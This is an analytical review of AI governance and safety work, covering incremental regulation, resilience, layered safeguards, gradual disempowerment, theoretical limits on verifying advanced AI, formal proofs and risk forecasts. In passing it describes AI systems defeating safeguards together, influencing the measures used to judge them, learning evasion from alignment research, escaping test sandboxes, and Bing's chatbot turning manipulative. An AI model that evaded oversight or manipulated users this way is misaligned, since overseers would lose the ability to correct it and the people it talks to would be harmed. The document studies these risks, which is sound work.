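Many people who work on AI policy expect many different institutions to make mistakes, notice them and correct them. They don't expect any single treaty, law or authority to make the transition safe. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* takes its title from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in 1955 whether humanity could survive its own technology. Von Neumann rejected a ban on dangerous technologies because their useful and harmful sides were too closely connected, and he doubted that nations would abolish war. He could recommend only a series of modest measures from year to year, and he expected most first guesses about new political institutions to be wrong.

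Caleb Watney heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and his job is to strengthen such institutions, so he is not a neutral judge of their value. His best evidence is how quickly expert opinion can reverse. Two or three years ago, he writes, most AI safety researchers wanted developers to include alignment research in a model's training data, so that the model would understand what people wanted from it. The emerging view is that developers should leave this research out, because a model can learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. If a law had required the earlier practice, developers would now have to keep doing something that researchers increasingly advise against.

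Watney counts the nuclear test bans, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the hotline between Washington and Moscow among the corrections that followed von Neumann's essay. Some came late, such as the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to agree on. Governments had about a quarter of a century to build the whole system, and Watney expects there to be far less time for AI.

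### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock call their version of this approach "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, but spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well later. Among other things, they would:

- require developers to report sensitive information to a secure federal office and publish the rest
- protect employees who report serious dangers, even when their company has broken no law
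- test models themselves and support independent evaluators
- help companies protect their models from theft
- hire more technical experts than current work requires

Most of this would cost developers little. Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would still be worth the money, given what is at stake. That is reasonable for money, but experts and political attention are much scarcer, and a government that uses them on a measure that achieves nothing has less of both for measures that might work.

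They also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to correct the threshold, while an agency could have changed it much faster.

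Officials may misuse the powers they are given. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list and propose that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Their list therefore has many ways to learn about a dangerous model but few ways to stop one. Improvised intervention can be clumsy, as when the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in the summer of 2026. The order covered only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but the company disabled the models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

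There may also be too little time to gather evidence before regulating. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes this objection to Amodei, who wanted to begin with transparency laws while predicting powerful AI within a year or two. The objection also applies to radical optionality, although Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, one could reasonably argue that we have already reached that point.

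Watney wants people to draft and test stronger laws in advance, because he thinks major policy tends to change suddenly after long periods of stability. The United States created NASA and the military research agency DARPA within a year of the Soviet Sputnik launch, and it rebuilt its domestic security system after the attacks of September 2001. If an AI disaster creates a similar opening, legislators will use whatever proposals are available, which may have been written in a panic or by the industry. Watney also wants an agency to investigate AI accidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, and about $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

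### Making society harder to damage

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend only on aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. Watney cites Nielsen's comparison with fire. People made cities safer from fire mainly through building codes, smoke detectors, insurance and fire brigades, and much less by improving matches.

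Preparations for engineered pandemics provide the clearest examples. Todd suggests in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that governments regularly sequence the genetic material in wastewater, which could reveal a new pathogen while it was still spreading unnoticed. They could also stockpile protective equipment for essential workers, clean indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light, and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. These measures would work whether or not AI helped design the pathogen, and they would also reduce ordinary disease.

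Resilience may be less neglected than it was. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. New weaknesses could therefore appear while funders are still paying to remove old ones.

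Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will limit how fast AI affects society. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform medicine or law overnight. It is much less reassuring about attacks, because a hacker can use AI against a hospital even if the hospital takes years to adopt it.

Much of this work falls outside government. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, studied what businesses and civil society could do, using existing research, interviews and five role-playing exercises at RAND. They identify three roles:

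- Companies that build or use AI would manage the technical risks. A frontier developer should have a separate risk team, a formal way to raise alarms, and a documented argument that its systems are safe. A small firm that only uses AI could begin by making one executive responsible, listing its AI uses, and letting people override important decisions.
- Large customers, investors and insurers would make safety a condition of their business.
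- Employers, unions, charities and community groups would retrain workers, prepare for local disruption and provide trustworthy information.

Cibralic and colleagues consider these actions feasible under existing laws and market conditions, which is an advantage when Congress is slow. Their evidence shows what such groups could do but doesn't measure how many accidents they would prevent. Customers have much less influence over models that a developer uses only internally than over products they can refuse to buy.

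### How layers of protection add up

The mathematical case for using many partial safeguards can look very strong. Suppose a dangerous AI system causes a catastrophe only if five safeguards all fail: the developer's own controls, an automatic monitor, an outside evaluator, a regulator and an emergency response. If each fails 10 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail together is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent.

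Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of an event that defeats all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The total risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 1.001 percent. That is roughly a thousand times higher than before, and almost all of the risk comes from the shared weakness.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance with a 1 percent common cause |
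|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.000% |

Adding safeguards beyond the third reduces the risk very little, whereas halving the probability of the common cause would halve the remaining risk. Testing each safeguard separately would hardly reveal the problem, because each would fail 10.9 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. Over 100 such dangerous situations, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 0.1 percent without the common cause and 63 percent with it.

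Several safeguards against AI risks could plausibly fail together from a common cause. The monitor, the evaluator and the regulator might all use the same AI model to read the evidence. An AI system far better at hacking and persuasion than its overseers might get past every safeguard in the same way. Competition could also lead companies and governments to relax their precautions at the same time. Watney adds that a failure in one area can undo progress in another. For example, uncertainty about antitrust law could stop companies from cooperating on safety.

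The real probabilities are unknown, but the calculation supports using safeguards that fail for different reasons. A regulator who relies on a developer's tests will probably be wrong whenever the tests are. An air filter removes a pathogen even if the developer, the evaluator and the regulator have all been fooled. This independence is one of the strongest arguments for resilience, although air filters would not help against an AI system that controlled the power supply.

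### Whether failures lead to corrections

Step-by-step adaptation works only if early failures are visible, people survive them, and institutions then change what they do. One early incident at least partly met all three conditions.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. In some conversations the chatbot called itself Sydney and became emotional, manipulative or hostile. The failure was highly visible because users posted the exchanges online and newspapers reported them, but it did little harm. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that commercial developers now usually modify their models to prevent similar behaviour.

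The correction did not remove the problem completely. Publishing the conversations had helped Microsoft notice the fault, but it also helped the fault spread, because the conversations became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues note that a few lines of prompting could make Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, behave much like Sydney.

Sydney was also an unusually easy case because Microsoft had released it to the public, anyone could recognise the bad behaviour, and the company was embarrassed enough to act quickly. Other faults are harder to see. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals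 used it, which nobody could have discovered by looking at a single patient.

People may not survive every failure, either. Todd writes that losing control of a sufficiently powerful AI system is a mistake humanity can make only once. Learning from lesser incidents may also be dangerous. If governments act only after three serious incidents, and each has a 5 percent chance of becoming an irreversible catastrophe, there is about a 14 percent chance that a catastrophe happens before they act.

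Visible incidents can also distract institutions from problems that develop slowly. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that each crisis takes money and skilled people away from prevention, until an institution can no longer plan ahead. The paper's simulation shows that this process is possible under its assumptions, but not that it is happening.

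### How people could lose power without a takeover

Adaptation also requires people to keep enough power to correct their mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose this power gradually, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on human work and cooperation, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

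Companies need workers, workers earn wages, and other companies try to make what those workers want. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American output, and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of output at around 60 percent for more than a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, much of that money will stop reaching people. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose to competitors that don't, so its managers have little choice even if they dislike the result.

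Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states to those that live mainly on oil revenue, whose rulers can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the country with machines would need its people still less. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that few people could understand.

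Cultures have depended on people to pass on their ideas, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. AI systems that create and spread ideas among themselves would weaken this limit. They could also discover which messages exploit human weaknesses much faster than people learn to resist those messages.

A healthy government might fail to correct a harmful economy, because damage in one system could spread to the others. Companies enriched by AI, for example, could spend their money on lobbying and changing public opinion. The usual proposal is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

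People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose people direct 95 percent of all spending and AI systems direct the other 5 percent. If human-directed spending grows by 2 percent a year and AI-directed spending by 20 percent, then after 20 years people would have about 49 percent more to spend but would direct only 42 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people could not afford basic necessities.

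The process might never produce an obvious failure to correct. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural change is especially hard to resist because culture shapes what people want. If AI gradually changed people's values, they might experience this as a change of mind rather than a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, connects this to everyday habits. If people who rely heavily on AI work more efficiently, their work could drive out the alternatives even if it reflects human values less well.

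### Replies and remedies

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that would worsen a decline but leave out the feedback that would slow it. Societies notice change, argue about it and organise against it. He thinks conflict over AI may cause major disruption before the technology itself does, which would make a smooth decline into powerlessness unlikely. There is already some evidence of resistance. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people oppose self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

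This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. But some of the strongest forms of resistance, such as strikes, work because employers and governments need people. If AI removes that need, opposition will probably be most effective early, when the harm is still hard to see.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether giving decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since people are often selfish or incompetent and aligned systems might serve them better. It would be odd to call a patient disempowered for following good medical advice, as long as she could still change doctors. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no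 realistic way to restore it.

Ownership might preserve that possibility, because people who no longer worked could still own shares in the companies that replaced them. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's warning that England's landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive. Norway stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the world will lose the features that protect people's influence, but concedes that they would be hard to recover if lost.

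Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring the problem first, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much of the economy it controls. Governments could then require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue. The researchers expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have more reason to evade them as AI became more valuable. They also propose faster democratic procedures and AI representatives that bargain on people's behalf, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

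*Position* (2026) recommends taxing the tokens that AI systems process, and doing so before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The timing makes sense, since voters would still have the power to decide how the money is spent. But the tax would make governments more dependent on AI revenue, and that dependence is part of the problem the tax is supposed to solve.

Sahoo would protect prevention budgets in the constitution and reserve some major decisions for human deliberation, even where AI would be faster. He accepts that this would be inefficient but thinks it is worth it to keep people able to govern. Other countries might not accept the same inefficiency. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

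## Whether people can govern systems more capable than themselves

Laws, treaties and outside evaluators work only if somebody can tell whether an AI system is dangerous. Several writers argue that people will no longer be able to tell once AI is much more capable than they are, or that nobody could ever be certain. If so, even an honest institution with full legal powers could not guarantee safety.

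### Judging a mind that people cannot follow

Political theorists have usually assumed that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds, so citizens can follow their rulers' reasons. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) asks what happens without that similarity. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited role in government, such as checking compliance with a treaty. It is trying to do its job, and people can override it and must regularly renew its mandate. He tests this arrangement against six conditions and treats each as essential.

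| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can follow and accept the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what the authority does, make it explain itself and penalise it | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or switch it off | Depends on technical progress |
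| Non-domination | Citizens can contest its decisions, so it has no power to interfere with them at will | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where more local bodies cannot | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |

Subsidiarity fails because a superintelligence would outperform local bodies at almost everything, so legislatures would keep giving it more to do. But independent reviewers might hold it to a fixed mandate. Resilience fails because everyone would depend on one system, but several systems that checked each other might solve that.

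The other two failures are harder to fix. A secret method can become legitimate if its owner reveals it, but a superintelligence might reason in ways that people could not follow even with full access. And an authority dominates people if it could interfere with them at will, even if it never does. Citizens can replace a bad official, but no reform would remove the gap in ability between them and a superintelligence.

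Rost also argues that separate checks on a superintelligence would weaken together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its head and appoint a new one. Every such check on a superintelligence would depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate what it did, so losing that ability would be a common-cause failure.

He says only briefly how this applies to people overseeing AI, but the argument is easy to adapt:

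1. People can guarantee that an AI system is safe only if they can judge its behaviour for themselves.
2. They cannot judge the behaviour of a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.
3. They will not be able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning.
4. Therefore they cannot guarantee that a superintelligence is safe.

The second premise is too strong, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how someone found those factors. People also judge surgeons by their results. Rost accepts that good results could support a limited kind of authority, but he warns that a superintelligence could influence the measures people use to judge it. Results also arrive too late if the first bad one is irreversible. The premise is therefore most plausible for decisions with slow or permanent effects, which matter most here.

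The third premise is uncertain. Rost acknowledges that if researchers learn to translate an AI system's reasoning into terms people understand, the legitimacy problem becomes an engineering problem.

One might also object that his premises assume his conclusion. His conditions come from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand their government, and he applies them to something he defines as far beyond human ability. He replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same tests. This shows that the tests do not rule out every institution, but the failure on legitimacy still follows largely from how he defines the case. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people could not be sure of their safety, not that a catastrophe would happen.

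### What no program can check

Another argument draws on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of the checker's prediction, making the checker wrong.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extend this result to harm:

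1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful only if T stops, so the checker would reveal whether T stops.
4. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others don't. No method can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the same trick of running T first. The theorem doesn't rule out checking properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines.

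These theorems show that no single method can certify every possible AI system, which leaves open whether a particular system can be certified. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the EA Forum, point out that the same reasoning rules out a general method for recognising calculators, yet people still build reliable calculators. A developer needs a proof only for the system it intends to run. A regulator could also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and reject any system the checker cannot prove safe. The regulator would then turn away some harmless systems but never approve a harmful one by mistake.

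An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now illustrates both the difficulty and this reply. They describe very simple imaginary computers with five internal states, about 40 of which seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases, and a proof-checking program confirmed the result. There is still no general method, and the difficulty grows very quickly with size, but people have determined whether each computer of that kind runs forever.

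Alfonseca and colleagues argue that proofs work only for restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence could run any program and would respond to the whole state of the world. But a system can run any program and still have limits that people can prove. If it sits inside a container that lets out only one digit, engineers can prove that nothing else will come out, whatever runs inside. It would be harder to prove that the digit is harmless, since a general might use it to choose among ten plans of attack.

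*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues from Rice's theorem that developers should build alignment into a system's design instead of testing for it afterwards, and should make every system stop after a limited number of steps. A forced stop removes the halting problem, but a system could do a lot of harm before it stopped.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer an argument of their own that would apply even to a single system:

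1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a simple method could predict whether a system's decisions were safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and know the result before deliberating.
3. Therefore no such method exists.

They defend the first premise mainly as intuitively plausible. Even if it is true, we can know that a decision will stay within certain limits without knowing what the decision will be. For example, a chess program can be certain to make a legal move even though nobody knows which move it will choose. But nobody has defined a safe action for AI as exactly as the rules of chess define a legal move.

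### Yampolskiy's case against permanent safety

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has used Rice's theorem and similar results to argue that nobody can fully control advanced AI, set out his position in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to extract the reasoning from a podcast interview he gave. In shortened form, it runs:

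1. To guarantee permanent safety, people would have to create the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
2. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
3. The system would keep learning and changing itself, and it could store parts of its code elsewhere, so a proof about one version might not cover the next.
4. One failure could end humanity, so there would be no second chance.
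5. Therefore nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

The first premise overstates what safety requires, because most bugs could never cause a catastrophe. The second is a good reason for doubt, but it describes past practice, not a limit on what is possible. The third is stronger. Developers would have to prove each change safe before allowing it, or stop the system from changing. Yampolskiy also compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine, which the laws of physics rule out. No known law rules out an AI system that never does serious harm.

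His conclusion is probably still right, because nobody can be completely certain that anything will work in the physical world for centuries. But the same is true of dams and vaccines. The argument is about whether a risk exists and gives little help in estimating its size.

Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who considers the dangers overstated. The two agree about what AI can do now and how bad human extinction would be, but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. No theorem about computation settles that disagreement. LeCun expects gradual progress, with countermeasures appearing alongside each new danger.

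### The assumptions behind "The Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, presents a more ambitious set of theorems. The main argument is:

1. More capable AI can do more damage, so society will tolerate fewer and fewer errors.
2. As AI becomes more capable, checking that errors are rare enough becomes impractical.
3. Therefore nobody will be able to show that highly capable AI is safe enough.

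Five groups of theorems support this argument, and each depends on a questionable assumption.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Safe systems are so rare that training will never find one | A small change can make any safe system unsafe |
| Checking a system takes far too long | The method must work for the hardest possible case |
| Developers can never collect enough data on rare disasters | The system must learn from real disasters |
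| The rules of safety do not fit in any feasible AI model | Safety consists of a vast number of unrelated rules |
| Training for capability makes AI less safe | The two goals generally conflict |

The first claim is that safe systems have zero volume in the space of possible systems, so a random choice would never find one. But a small change makes a safe system unsafe only if it was already close to the borderline. For example, a network that outputs zero by a wide margin will still output zero after a small change. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems (0.372 percent) had less than a 1 percent chance of doing harm. That standard is looser than the theorem's, but developers also don't choose systems at random.

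A related theorem is based on counting the ways a system could behave. A system with four yes-or-no inputs can face 16 situations, and if it answers yes or no in each, it could behave in 65,536 ways. If safety requires a particular answer in each of the 16 situations, only one of those ways is safe. But if only one situation is dangerous and the other answers don't matter, half of them are safe. The result therefore depends on how much safety restricts the system's behaviour.

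The claim about checking is sounder. To show that a system is safe for every input, a checker may have to consider an enormous number of cases, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all such problems. Engineers still solve many large problems of this kind when they check computer chip designs. Yao replies that a capable, misaligned system would search for the cases its checkers had missed. That is a good reason not to rely on average performance, but developers could also choose designs that are easier to check.

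The remaining claims are partly empirical, so mathematics alone cannot settle them. It takes about three million trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a disaster that happens once in a million trials. This matters if AI learns only from experience. But engineers learned to prevent many kinds of nuclear accident by studying physics, simulations and smaller failures, without seeing each kind happen. Researchers would have to measure whether training for capability reduces safety.

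Yao gives three options: keep AI simple enough to check, accept a risk that nobody can verify, or find ways to build systems that are safe by design. The theorems therefore do not rule out safe AI from developers who are willing to restrict what they build.

### What a proof can guarantee

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose such an approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

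- A world model describes how the AI system's surroundings behave and what its actions could do.
- A safety specification states precisely what must not happen.
- A verifier proves that the system obeys the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. In the world model, the river raises the water by at most half a metre an hour, and the gates take an hour to open, after which they can release water as fast as it arrives. The specification requires that water never flow over the top. A verifier could prove that the dam is safe if the gates always begin to open when the water is a metre from the top, because the water can rise only half a metre before they are open. This partly answers the argument from comprehension, since people need to understand the specification and trust the verifier, but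 they don't need to understand the AI's reasoning, such as how it forecasts rain.

A safety proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. In 1963, part of a mountain slid into the reservoir behind the Vajont Dam in Italy and sent a huge wave over the top. The dam held, but the wave killed about 2,000 people. A world model that included only the river would have missed the landslide. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that the model cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. That may be possible for a dam, but it is much harder for a system that talks to millions of people and writes its own software.

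Until recently, proofs about software also took an enormous amount of work. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 widely used open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

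EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs about small test programs that feed data to libraries. Each proof shows that a program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. A separate program called Rocq checked every proof, so people didn't have to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks, and Claude repaired some of the bugs it found.

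This is strong evidence against the view that proofs will always be limited to a few specialised programs. But the guarantee applies to a model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory and only one task running at a time. It also doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries, such as one that turns every photograph upside down without causing a crash.

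In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company sells help with this, but they are right that a poor specification can make a correct proof worthless. If the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order, a program that deletes the list will satisfy it.

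To get from a proof about software to a guarantee for the world, one would need this argument:

1. The AI system has a certain property in a model of the world.
2. The model includes everything in the real world that could matter.
3. The property is enough to prevent a catastrophe.
4. Therefore the system will not cause a catastrophe.

A proof checker can confirm only the first premise. People have to judge the other two, and for a general AI system they have very little evidence to judge them by. The software in a military drone could work perfectly while its operator used it to attack civilians. Nobody knows how to express "does not help anyone seize power" as a mathematical formula. Even if a developer proved its own system safe, that would not stop a rival from building one without a proof.

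Proofs may be more useful for the safeguards around AI than for AI itself. The program that isolates a model during a test has a much narrower job than the model, so engineers can specify that job more exactly. Verified isolation software could close some of the routes agents use to escape from tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Treaty inspectors could also rely more on records of what chips computed if someone had proved that the recording software worked. These uses would lower the risk, but people could still misconfigure a proven safeguard or switch it off.

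### Whether safety work could backfire

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that making AI safer could be worse than doing nothing. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her to climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form:

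1. A serious AI failure will happen at some point. (They define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore people should not adopt safety measures.

They present this as a puzzle whose conclusion most people will find hard to accept, and they consider three kinds of reply.

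Optimists deny the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment. They also argue that near-perfect safety requires far more precision than causing damage does. Even if safety kept up with the danger on average, one lapse could cause a disaster.

Others would limit the damage when a failure happens, which challenges the second premise. The philosophers do not object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, but they think such measures are subject to the same human limits and could encourage developers to build more powerful AI.

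The last group of replies, which the philosophers call holism, looks beyond the first failure. People might learn from a serious accident, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. The best case for holism is an example the philosophers give themselves. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and someone can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. The philosophers reply that AI catastrophe is less certain than the later attacks, and that making AI look safe could attract investment and bring a catastrophe sooner.

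The argument holds even if failure isn't certain. Suppose AI without safety measures is sure to cause an accident that kills 10,000 people. With safety measures, any accident would come later and kill a million. The measures then reduce expected deaths only if they cut the chance of an accident below 1 percent. Lowering the chance of failure is therefore not enough if the damage grows by a larger factor.

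However, this comparison assumes that an early failure would end the climb. AI companies kept building stronger models after the July break-in, although it was far too mild to count as a failure by the philosophers' definition. If developers continue after each accident, people who refuse safety measures may suffer both the early accidents and the worst one. Cappelen and colleagues say their reasoning applies again to each new climb, but this is true only if AI cannot become much more powerful without the safety measures. The break-in did start a campaign to slow development, which gives some support to the idea that an early scare can be useful.

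*AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Scientific American by the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt, makes a simpler version of the argument. Hunt thinks imperfect safety work encourages reckless development, and he calls for a pause. Yampolskiy agrees that no solution will be perfect but thinks the work may still be worthwhile. He told Hunt it might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 percent to 2 percent.

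The third premise is also false for some important safety measures. It holds for techniques that make powerful models reliable enough to sell, because the sales help fund the next generation, but limits on computing power or the pace of research would tend to make AI less powerful at any given date. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that someone who accepts their argument might favour restrictions on hardware or a ban on certain kinds of AI research.

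## What forecasters say about the risk

The arguments against a guarantee don't show how large the risk is, which could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers who want to estimate it have to ask people for their judgment. In 2026, some began asking AI systems too.

### From the 2022 tournament to the 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, and 80 superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The tournament rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

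According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) from any cause by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups were further apart on extinction caused by AI, where the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

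In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 respondents how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers ranging from 0 to 70 percent. Wording affected the answers. Other respondents considered only cases where people lose control of AI, and their median was higher, at 10 percent, even though a narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

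The newest human forecasts come from the institute's standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

In September the institute asked four leading AI models nearly the same question, as it reports in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. In November Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers Grace's question. Their answers were much closer together than the researchers' had been, and the middle 90 percent of them fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent.

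| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
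| 241 AI models, 2026 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |

The two 5 percent figures in this table refer to different outcomes. A permanent takeover by AI systems that killed no one would count only under Grace's question, while an AI-designed pandemic that killed a billion people, with the rest recovering, would count only under the panel's.

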